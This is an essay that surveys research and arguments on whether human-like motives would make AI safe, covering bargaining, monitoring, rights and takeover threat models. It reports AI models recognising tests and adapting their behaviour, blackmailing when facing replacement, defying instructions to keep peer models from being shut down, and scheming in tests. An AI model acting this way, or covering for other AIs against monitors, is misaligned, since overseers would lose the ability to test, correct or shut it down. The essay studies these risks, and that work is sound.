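In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who now works at the AI company Anthropic but was speaking for himself, contrasted AI development with human evolution. Natural selection gave people desires that led them to have children, but people later invented contraception. Early humans could not be tested in a modern city, whereas developers can test an AI in thousands of invented situations before they release it and retrain it if they dislike the results.

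This advantage depends on the AI behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues report that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. Carlsmith agrees that testing loses much of its value if an AI deliberately misleads its testers, so developers would have to rule out such deception another way.

An AI does not need to compete with people for food or mates, two of the oldest reasons for fighting, but it does need electricity and land for data centres. If its designers have given it human ambition, it may also want rank, which it cannot share. The lack of biological needs is therefore less reassuring if the AI has every human drive than if it has none.

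Most neighbouring human groups live in peace, but they usually share a government or can retaliate if attacked. People living beside a superintelligence might have neither protection, and they might not recover from a single outbreak of violence.

Selection would continue after an AI's release, which Mohseni's model also covers. Suppose AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and a caring AI leaves people 10% of its resources while a selfish one leaves them nothing. Selfish AIs then spread unless punishment takes, on average, at least 10% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and confiscate everything they have, the average loss is 50% and selfish AIs die out. If monitors catch only one in twenty, the average loss is 5% and selfish AIs spread.

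The result is less stable if AIs do the monitoring and the selfish ones don't report each other. Suppose monitors would catch 20% of selfish AIs if every monitor were honest. Selfish AIs then die out if they make up less than half of the population, and take it over if they make up more than half.

This helps settle the dispute between Hendrycks, who expects competition to make AIs selfish, and Boudry and Friederich, who compare AI developers to animal breeders. Breeders can keep a herd docile as long as they can tell which animals aren't docile.

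### Would a human be safe with that much power?

Being like a human has so far counted in an AI's favour. In *An even deeper atheism*, which follows his essay on Hanson, Carlsmith asks how much it should count, because people might not be safe around a human with a superintelligence's power either.

Carlsmith starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by almost the right values might be worth almost nothing. If its designers forgot that people dislike boredom, for example, that future might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary choices, such as whether to steal from the poor, and still disagree about extreme ones. A very powerful mind could search an enormous range of possible worlds for the one it values most. That world would probably be extreme, so the mind's high rating of it would no longer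 be evidence that people with slightly different values would like it.

This reasoning also applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with a pleasant life in a simulation. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups often read the same blogs and think in similar ways, but with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might empty it of life. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, the kind of self-regarding desire that set Francis against Charles.

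If small differences in values are ruinous, people should trust nobody else with great power. They should not even trust their future selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism than Yudkowsky's because it involves no faith even in other people. He does not hold this view, and thinks many humans would do far better with such power than an AI that only wanted paperclips. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step of the reasoning is wrong.

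The claim that a small omission ruins everything is one weak step, because its truth depends on how good things combine. Suppose a good future needs ten things, such as pleasure, variety and friendship, and a ruler with 100 units to divide cares about only nine of them. If the future's value is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, an even split among all ten is worth 31.6 and the ruler's even split among nine is worth 30, or 5% less. If the value is instead the product of the ten amounts, the ruler's future is worth nothing, since one amount is zero. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites, similarly objects that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference.

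Another reply is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith considers this a convenient guess that nobody has yet defended. Perhaps selfish desires would also fade once everyone had plenty, and people would act on their more impartial values instead. But if plenty can satisfy human desires, it might satisfy an AI's too.

Carlsmith answers that no human has ever had unlimited power. People have always differed in their values, and they live together partly because of shared norms and partly because of checks and balances. On this view, making AI safe is at least partly a problem about the balance of power. He warns that AI may destroy that balance. Several powerful AIs could also keep one another in check and still ignore people who had nothing to offer them.

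A reader of the essay replied that if we should worry about every newcomer with different values, we should also worry about ordinary population growth, which adds people with other values and reduces everyone's share of power. The reader doubted that life would be better with 800 million people than with 8 billion. This is a fair objection to treating every difference in values as a threat. But new people arrive as babies, grow up among the people already here and end up about as strong as them. The reader also made an exception for AIs that are warlike or that band together against humans, and human history is a reason to worry about both.

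In his later talk, Carlsmith rejects the assumption that developers must build an AI fit to rule the universe. They could instead aim for one that follows instructions safely and accepts correction. He knows of no argument that this goal is as fragile as perfect values are supposed to be. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would make, such as labeling a doctored picture of a gorilla as a school bus, but they still work well on most new pictures.

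Carlsmith's essay therefore suggests that the value of human-like motivations depends on whether people can still correct the AI. An AI they can correct does not need perfect values, human or otherwise, but resemblance to humans is a weak guarantee of good behavior in an AI that nobody can correct, because people have never had to trust one another that much.

### Could people and AIs strike a bargain?

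People and AIs could negotiate while neither side has overwhelming power. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein grants that most conflicts do not end in war, but gives three reasons to think that people and AIs would find it unusually hard to settle.

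People and AIs would probably disagree about who would win a war between them. Rival countries can study each other's armies and past wars, but people and AIs have never fought one. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. Such a war would also differ from wars between people, because germ weapons would not affect computers and an AI might fight for control of networks more than for land. Goldstein also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile. People who were certain of winning for that reason would see no need to offer AIs anything.

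Power would also shift quickly. AIs tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may start to improve themselves. People would then have a reason to attack before the AIs grew stronger, and AIs that expected this would have a reason to attack first. Some concessions would also shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as Finland feared it would be after giving Stalin the islands he wanted.

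Finally, the two sides might be unable to keep a war limited. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies often hold back at obvious lines, such as a river or the difference between gas and other weapons. They can do this without an agreement because each expects the other to notice the same line. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

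Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 0.4*p*, while unlimited war is worth 0.3*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.2*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than one half, so it makes sense for each side only if it thinks the other will probably hold back too.

Human armies have often limited their fighting because both sides have cities, civilians and prisoners to protect. AIs may have none of these, and some of their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein therefore thinks similarity to people would make peace more likely. This is an argument for human-like AI, although it depends more on AIs having similar bodies, territory and ways of reasoning than on their being kind.

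*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a related danger as a game. People decide whether to trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI decides whether to stay peaceful or seize control. Peace can be stable if each side expects it, but conflict can also be stable if each side expects the other to attack. If seizing control serves the AI at least as well as staying peaceful, even when people trust it, only conflict is stable.

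These arguments do not require the AI to hate people or resemble them, so the historical evidence about shifting power and broken promises carries over to AI more easily than the evidence about tribal hatred.

Part of the human record applies even if AIs have no ambition or fear, because they would be bargaining with people who have both. Goldstein expects people to see AIs as an out-group. Politicians might blame AIs for unemployment and start a conflict to distract the public, as some scholars think Argentina's rulers did when they invaded the Falklands in 1982.

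Goldstein leaves out AIs much stronger than humanity. Such an AI might not bargain with people, just as people do not bargain with ants. A comment on the LessWrong post *Will AI and humanity go to war?* compares it to an asteroid or an earthquake. Until AIs are that strong, trade might keep the peace, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose legal rights for AIs to encourage it. Mohseni objects that AIs would gain less and less from trading with people as they came to need them less.

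### What language models learn from the human record

Whether history's lessons about motives also carry over depends on what motives AIs have. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Sornette, Lera and Wu argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) that these models learn coercion from it as well as cooperation.

Laws, treaties, business deals and histories all describe how people treat one another. Sornette and colleagues sort these relationships into four types identified by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who co-wrote *Virtuous Violence*: sharing within a group, authority, equal exchange and market pricing. Blackmail combines authority and market pricing, because the blackmailer has power over the victim and names a price. Sornette and colleagues see it as an extreme case of a common pattern that also includes ultimatums and the treaties that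 colonial powers imposed.

Many models resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 tests, which simulated situations where the models faced conflicting goals or replacement. Sornette and colleagues do not regard this as a malfunction. People in a difficult position often do the same when they have leverage over someone. Developers later train models to be polite and helpful, but Sornette and colleagues think this only makes cooperative patterns more prominent, while coercive ones remain and can return when the stakes are high and power is unequal. If so, language models resemble humans in the way that matters to the argument from history.

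Sornette and colleagues did no experiments, but earlier work allows a partial test. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models write sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", 2,000 for each model. Another program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that received only those opening words, 52 wrote positive sentences more often after "We are" than after "They are", and 50 wrote negative sentences more often after "They are". The researchers also analysed human sentences from the web, and trained some of the models further on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats.

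| Source of the sentences | Increase in the odds of a positive sentence after "We are" | Increase in the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" |
|---|---|---|
| People writing on the web | 68% | 70% |
| Models given only the opening words | 93% | 115% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models | 86% | 83% |
| The same models after training on partisan posts | 361% | 550% |

These results support the claim that models learn hostility between groups from what people write, but they give less support to the claim that developers can only cover it up. When Hu and colleagues removed every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the partisan posts, a small model trained on the rest was about as biased as before its partisan training, or less. Models that developers had trained to give answers people prefer also tended to show less bias.

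But the experiments measured the tone of single sentences, and nobody threatened the models or gave them power over anyone. They therefore did not test Sornette and colleagues' prediction that coercion returns under pressure. Blackmail under pressure also might not come from imitation, because a system that pursues a goal may work out that threats are useful. A better test would be to train a model on text without any coercion and then put it under the same pressure. If it still tried blackmail, imitation could not be the whole explanation.

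The written record is also a biased sample of human life, because writers give more space to wars than to neighbours who get along. Sornette and colleagues think that everyday cooperation is still far more common than conflict in the text models are trained on, and that this is why models are helpful in ordinary conditions.

### Do AIs take each other's side?

When a language model writes "we", the word usually refers to a group of people. Hu and colleagues' results therefore show that models copy human loyalties, not that models are loyal to other AIs.

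Walter Laurito and colleagues came closer to testing that in a 2025 study in *PNAS*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several other models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by an AI. The models tended to prefer the AI's description, and more strongly than human judges did. They may simply have preferred a style like their own. The effect could still harm people if AIs came to decide whom to hire or what to buy.

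A 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz looked at something more like loyalty. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the researchers invented a company called OpenBrain and gave a model a job there, such as evaluating another model or managing its files. If it did the job properly, the company would shut the other model down. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the conference version, adds Claude Opus 4.5.

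All of these models sometimes protected the other model by acting against their instructions, although nobody had asked them to protect it. Particle.news' *Study Finds Leading AI Models Defy Orders to Protect Peer Systems* gives rates of 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 97% for Gemini 3 Pro in tests where the other model was friendly, but the two rates are for different actions.

This looks like the loyalty in parochial altruism. The study did not find the hostility, and Brewer's work suggests that one can occur without the other. The models may also have been reluctant to destroy anything valuable, rather than loyal to AIs as such, or they may have acted out the kind of story in which a character saves a friend. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could threaten a person's life's work, or a useful program that is not an AI, and see whether the models protected it as often as they protected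 other AIs.

Whatever its cause, this behaviour matters for safety because Carlsmith's balance of power and Mohseni's monitors both work better if AIs do not cover for one another. In-group policing helps human groups keep the peace, and a group of AIs that protected its members from people would be doing the opposite.

### How human-like are current models?

The leading models of 2026 are very human-like in conversation. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans, and note that a few researchers think AI has already reached human-level intelligence. But social skill is not the same as human motivation, since a con man may understand exactly what his victim feels and not care.

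The evidence on whether AI motives resemble human ones is mixed. Carlsmith thinks it may be useful to see an AI assistant as a character that training has drawn out of human writing. In one experiment he mentions, researchers trained a model to write bad computer code, and it began to behave badly in other ways too, as if it had concluded that it was the sort of person who would write such code. The change is odd, but it depends on human ideas about character. But Carlsmith also quotes private reasoning that few people would recognise as their own way of thinking, in which an OpenAI model repeats the phrase "they parted illusions" over and over while it considers whether to cheat.

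He also points out that if models were completely alien underneath, they might by now have started reasoning that they want nothing humans want and should therefore take over. As of late 2025, he had not seen any model do this. Models had schemed in tests, but for more familiar reasons, such as getting a high score or surviving. This is weak evidence that models are not completely alien, though it isn't evidence that they are kind.

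Current models therefore differ from both the aliens that Yudkowsky and Soares fear and the AIs that Byrnes hopes to build. They learned how people behave mainly by reading about it, and they lack the innate drives that Byrnes would put into a reward function. For someone living beside an AI, the lack of innate drives may matter less than it seems, because an AI that imitates loyalty can protect its own side as well as one that feels it. But imitation is a poor basis for predicting what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has ever written from experience about being stronger than all of humanity.

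## Could AI be given safer motivations than humans have?

Developers may not have to accept whatever motives an AI picks up from human writing. They could try to give it only the better human drives, or train it to refuse harmful actions whatever else it wants. If neither worked reliably, laws and contracts might still prevent conflict, as they often do between people who distrust each other.

### Sympathy without spite

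Byrnes has the most detailed plan for copying only the better drives. He would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out their hostile counterparts, Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he suggests that one brain circuit produces the two friendly rewards. The two hostile rewards are the same ones with the sign reversed for enemies, and he suspects that a different group of brain cells produces them. In an AI's code, a single number could record whether the AI regards someone as a friend (positive) or an enemy (negative). If programmers kept that number positive for everyone, the hostile rewards would never arise.

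He thinks, however, that an AI lacking a major human emotion such as spite might be bad at sympathising, because people sympathise partly by briefly simulating what someone else feels. The AI might therefore need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

The evidence on parochial altruism mostly supports Byrnes here. Loyalty to one's own group and hostility to other groups often occur together, but Brewer found almost no correlation between them in East Africa. In experiments, most people would rather help their own side than hurt the other. But an AI without hostility could still favour its own side, and favouritism can be enough to cause violence.

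Suppose that seizing some land would bring an AI's side a benefit of 10 and cost people 40.

1. If the AI enjoys people's losses half as much as it values its own side's gains, seizing the land is worth 10 + 20 = 30 to it.
2. If it has no spite and no sympathy, seizing the land is still worth 10.
3. If it values people's welfare at a tenth of its own side's, seizing the land is worth 10 − 4 = 6.
4. It will leave the land alone only if it values people's welfare at more than a quarter of its own side's.

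The settlers who took California wanted land and gold, and they would have wanted both just as much without spite. The number in Byrnes's code therefore has to be large enough as well as positive.

Byrnes thinks an AI without spite would still have a reason to fight bullies, because it would sympathize with their victims. But sympathy can also motivate violence against people who are wrongly seen as a threat. Many Rwandans who killed Tutsi thought they were protecting their own families. An AI that cared deeply about one group and had false beliefs about another could attack the second group without taking any pleasure in it.

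### Whom would it care about?

Byrnes worries about three ways his plan could fail. One is that the AI might end up with the wrong moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare it cares about for their own sake. If the circle is too small, the AI might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria. It might also divert resources from people to the "welfare" of teddy bears if the circle is too large.

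He thinks innate detectors for things like faces, voices and ways of walking help trigger social feelings in humans. Programmers could build similar detectors into an AI. He would tune them to people rather than animals, and expects the AI would then treat animals well to the extent that people want it to.

But people can recognise someone as human without feeling sympathy for them. The killers in Rwanda could see their victims' faces and hear them speak, and some hid one Tutsi while they hunted others. Part of the reason, as Byrnes describes, is that sympathy with someone who is suffering is unpleasant, so people have a motive to shut that person out. An AI with Sympathy Reward would have the same motive, and it would be strongest when the AI was about to cause a great deal of suffering.

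### Good behaviour when nobody can punish it

Another worry is that people are honest and helpful partly because someone might catch them if they weren't. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time and presents both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist points out that people want status. A superintelligence that wanted human admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies nobody could detect, so it would never imagine getting caught. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate only when they have roughly equal power.

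The optimist replies that the wish for approval also grows into pride, which needs no audience. Some people try to act in ways that Jesus or a cartoon character would admire, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into approving. Byrnes also notices that he fears getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public. He seems to care about being honest, not only about what others think of him.

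The pessimist answers that pride fades without occasional contact with people who might object, and that unchecked power corrupts. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". The counterexample is weak because, as Byrnes admits, Lee did not have absolute power, and because his government held some opponents for years without trial.

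Perhaps programmers could find whatever makes human pride depend on other people and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this because programmers would face a dilemma. If they keep correcting an AI's feelings about what is good, new technology will eventually create situations where the corrections reward the wrong thing. If they stop, the AI's old feelings may no longer fit its new understanding of the world.

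Byrnes concludes that good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. An AI that learned mainly from people's approval would probably learn to seem honest, which is easier than learning to be honest. He would rather start with an AI that hates confusion and enjoys understanding things, and hope it comes to take pride in telling the truth. He thinks his own honesty developed this way, but admits the plan sounds convoluted.

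There is some historical evidence for each side. Britain's campaign against the slave trade and India's protection of North Sentinel Island helped people who could not retaliate, so restraint doesn't require fear of the victim. But British politicians and Indian officials still had to answer to other people at home. Australian special forces soldiers murdered prisoners despite their training, and they had little to fear from anyone because their comrades helped them hide it. No human has ever been so powerful that nobody could punish, criticise or remove them, so nobody knows whether pride would be enough to restrain someone in that position.

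### When desires wear down virtues

Byrnes also worries that an AI's desire for some outcome could gradually overcome the virtues that constrain it. An AI that wants to maximize pleasant feeling and also to respect social norms might slowly change the norms until people accepted a future containing only pleasant feeling. Each step could be acceptable by the norms of the time.

The optimist in the dialogue thinks a virtuous AI would notice where the steps were leading and object, because human cultures drift when nobody directs them, while a single superintelligence could plan ahead. The optimist also argues that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should do some good without overriding everything else, since an overwhelming reward would make the AI pursue bliss ruthlessly and a negligible one would do nothing. That may be true, but the safe range could be very narrow, and nobody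 knows where it is.

Britain's history suggests that the worry is reasonable. Parliament removed the extra duties on slave-grown sugar because British people wanted cheaper sugar, not because they had come to think that slavery was right.

Byrnes expects his plan to fail, and favours it only because the alternatives he knows seem worse. In the version he likes best, the AI would try to understand the dangers of later AIs and explain the options to people, who would then decide what to do. This relies less on the AI's kindness than letting it act alone would. But if the AI were superhumanly persuasive, it could end up making the decisions anyway.

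### Training an AI to refuse

An AI may be safe even if it wants a different future than people do, as long as it refuses to do certain things to bring that future about. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safety depends mostly on such refusals. He uses "human-like" in an unusual sense, to mean motives built out of human concepts, so an AI that wanted only paperclips would count if it meant by "paperclip" what people mean. But if he is right, it also matters less whether an AI's drives resemble human ones.

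The refusals he has in mind depend on the action itself, not its outcome. Someone who follows a rule against lying won't lie now, even if their honesty will lead them to tell five lies later.

Carlsmith thinks that an AI could learn such a rule imperfectly and still be safe. Two honest people may disagree about whether a bizarre hypothetical counts as lying, but they agree about almost all ordinary cases. An AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept slightly different from honesty, and this would do no harm if the two concepts matched in every case the AI met. His argument about fragile value suggests that slightly wrong values would be riskier in an AI that tried to create the best possible world.

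He lists four things that affect whether an AI turns against the people in charge of it: how much it wants the power it would gain, how much it dislikes the actions it would have to take, how much it fears failure, and how satisfied it is with its best peaceful option. Suppose it values the power at 100, the peaceful option at 60, failure at −50, and the necessary actions at −30.

1. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 30, or 150*p* − 80.
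2. With a 90% chance of success, the attempt is worth 55, so the AI stays peaceful.
3. If it is certain to succeed, the attempt is worth 70, so it goes ahead.
4. To hold back even then, it would have to dislike the actions by more than 40.

Fear of failure can't restrain an AI that has no chance of failing. Chimpanzees and human raiders similarly prefer to attack when they run little risk.

One of Carlsmith's reservations about relying on refusals is that an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying, and a very capable AI would have many ways to choose from. States have often got around similar rules. When conquest became less acceptable, some seized small, thinly populated areas instead, or overthrew a government and left the country's borders alone. California banned slavery in its first constitution and then legalised the indenture of Indians.

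It is also hard to decide how strong an AI's refusals should be. An AI with a weak rule against lying will break it if it can gain enough by lying. An AI with an absolute rule may become so obsessed with avoiding any chance of lying that it isn't much use. An AI could also behave well in tests to mislead its developers, and strange motives make its behavior outside tests harder to predict. Carlsmith also wonders whether advanced minds strongly tend to want to live by their own aims rather than serve someone else.

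He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, because people can still limit what these AIs can do, and the AIs could help make later ones safe. He finds the idea of relying on a superintelligence with alien drives extremely scary.

People can keep refusing to do something despite suffering greatly for it. The Moriori kept their law against killing even though it helped their invaders enslave them. More often, though, people give in. In Reserve Police Battalion 101, most of the men assigned to the firing squads kept shooting, although their commander protected those who refused.

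The battalion also shows a gap in Carlsmith's proposal, which is mainly about AIs that turn against the people instructing them. The policemen were doing what their government wanted. An AI that always followed instructions could be safe for the people who controlled it but very dangerous for everyone else. By Straus's estimate, at least 175,000 people took part in the killing in Rwanda, and each of them could have refused, though often at some risk. A government with obedient AIs would need far fewer people to agree. The AI would therefore also have to refuse orders to attack innocent people, and someone would have to decide which orders those are.

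### Rights and contracts

People who want different things can often live together because they follow the same conventions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats norms as tools that communities develop for this purpose, not as truths that everyone has to accept. It describes personhood as one of these tools, a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. For example, a society could let an AI sign contracts without letting it vote.

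Courts treat some things as persons for practical reasons. A ship can cause great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, there would be no owner to sue, but a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

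Giving each AI a registered identity could also help keep disputes small. In Fearon and Laitin's model, a dispute may spread when outsiders can't tell who wronged them and punish the whole group. If each AI were registered, people could punish the one responsible. That would be harder if AIs could copy themselves, because the copies might carry on after a court had seized the original. A superintelligence might also resist seizure, which a ship can't do.

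Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs legal rights to prevent a war between people and AIs. Today an AI belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company has a strong reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI then has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to defeat it before it can. Salib and Goldstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, since both sides would be better off at peace.

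Threats of punishment would not solve the problem, because the AI already expects its owners to switch it off. A promise to leave it running wouldn't either, because the AI could not be sure people would keep the promise as AIs became more capable. A treaty in which each side agreed not to destroy the other would be unenforceable, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. For example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and together the deals would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

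Trade helped keep the peace in India's medieval ports, where Hindus and Muslims each offered something that the other could neither copy nor seize. But trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side gains enough from it. Suppose an AI could gain 100 by seizing everything now, or 10 a year from trade. Trade is better for the AI if it expects to trade for more than 10 years. If the gain from trade falls to 1 a year, trade would have to last more than 100 years, and if the gain falls to zero, seizing everything is better no matter how long trade would last.

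Salib and Goldstein think people will have something to sell for longer than many expect. Even if AIs become better than people at everything, their time may be so valuable that they benefit from hiring people for less important tasks. Mohseni replies that human work could be worth something to an AI and still not earn people enough to be as well off as they were before AI. Salib and Goldstein do not claim to have a complete solution, and their argument does not cover AIs so advanced that people have nothing to offer them.

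*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs permanent ownership of the computers they need and of their own weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. It argues that even a superintelligence would have reasons to keep to this arrangement, because it would protect AIs from one another as well as from people. But AIs could respect one another's rights and ignore people's. Similarly, for a century after 1815, European powers took no established colonies from one another while they conquered much of Africa and Asia. Permanent ownership could also stop people from correcting or switching off a dangerous AI.

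*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) suggests that rights and safety may conflict less sharply because people could take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. It also argues that a stable legal status might encourage advanced AIs to cooperate. But an AI that had work to finish, or doubted that anyone would switch it back on, would still have a reason to resist being taken offline.

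### Living with different values

Even an AI with strange aims could live peacefully alongside people if it kept to its own share of the world. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* distinguishes the fear that AIs will kill people and take what they own from the fear that AIs will gain power and use it for things that people find worthless. People often conflate the two.

Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who mainly want to make paperclips. They fill their garages with them and bother nobody. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He then supposes that they gradually become the most powerful group by honest means and turn nearly everything beyond Earth into paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but not the same kind of wrong as murder or invasion.

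Niceness, in his sense, includes caring somewhat about what others want simply because they want it. He thinks people should show it too, and that peaceful AIs should have some influence over the future even if their values differ from ours. Such treatment might also make AIs more willing to work with people. The human record is encouraging here, since the tribes of the upper Xingu trade and intermarry despite their different languages, and most neighbouring groups elsewhere live in peace without wanting the same things.

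But Carlsmith accepts that tolerance often benefits the people practising it because they have roughly equal power. He thinks people and AIs may also pass through an important period of roughly equal power. He admits that a future in which everyone obeyed the law could still be terrible, for instance if people gradually lost their property through legal deals. Courts can also approve seizures already made by force, as one did when it awarded nearly all of the Chatham Islands to the invaders.

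### Would the institutions hold?

Mohseni's model gives a condition for institutions to protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them. The share of the AI's output that depends on people, plus the share they could destroy if talks failed, must be larger than the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose people need 10% of an AI's output. If 5% of the output depends on them and they could destroy another 8%, the AI could lose 13%, which can be enough reason to give them what they need. If the output then grows tenfold and people can still do only the same amount of damage, the 8% becomes 0.8%. The AI could now lose only 5.8%, so it has no reason to give people the 10% they need.

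A law might still protect people if something forced the AI to obey it. But enforcement would have to come from a constraint inside the AI itself or from another powerful AI, which would need a reason to care about people. People would then depend on an AI's motives again, which they had turned to institutions to avoid. Mohseni therefore recommends making binding commitments while people can still halt the development of stronger AIs, because any later deal will reflect people's weaker position.

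The model can also be used to estimate how much an AI would have to care about people to leave them the resources they need. The benefit to people of getting those resources is set to 1, and *c* is what the AI gives up by leaving them. If the AI divides its concern between its own goal and human welfare, the share it gives to human welfare must be at least *c* / (*c* + 1). That minimum is half when *c* is 1 and 99% when *c* is 99.

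These percentages depend on how one measures the AI's goal against human welfare, so only the trend means much. The trend depends on the AI always having a use for more resources. India needs only a little sympathy to protect the people of North Sentinel because it has hardly any use for their island. An AI with easily satisfied wants could likewise leave people alone without giving up much, so limiting what an AI wants may protect people as much as making it kind. Someone who wants to stand above everyone else always has a use for more resources, which is a reason not to give an AI human ambition.
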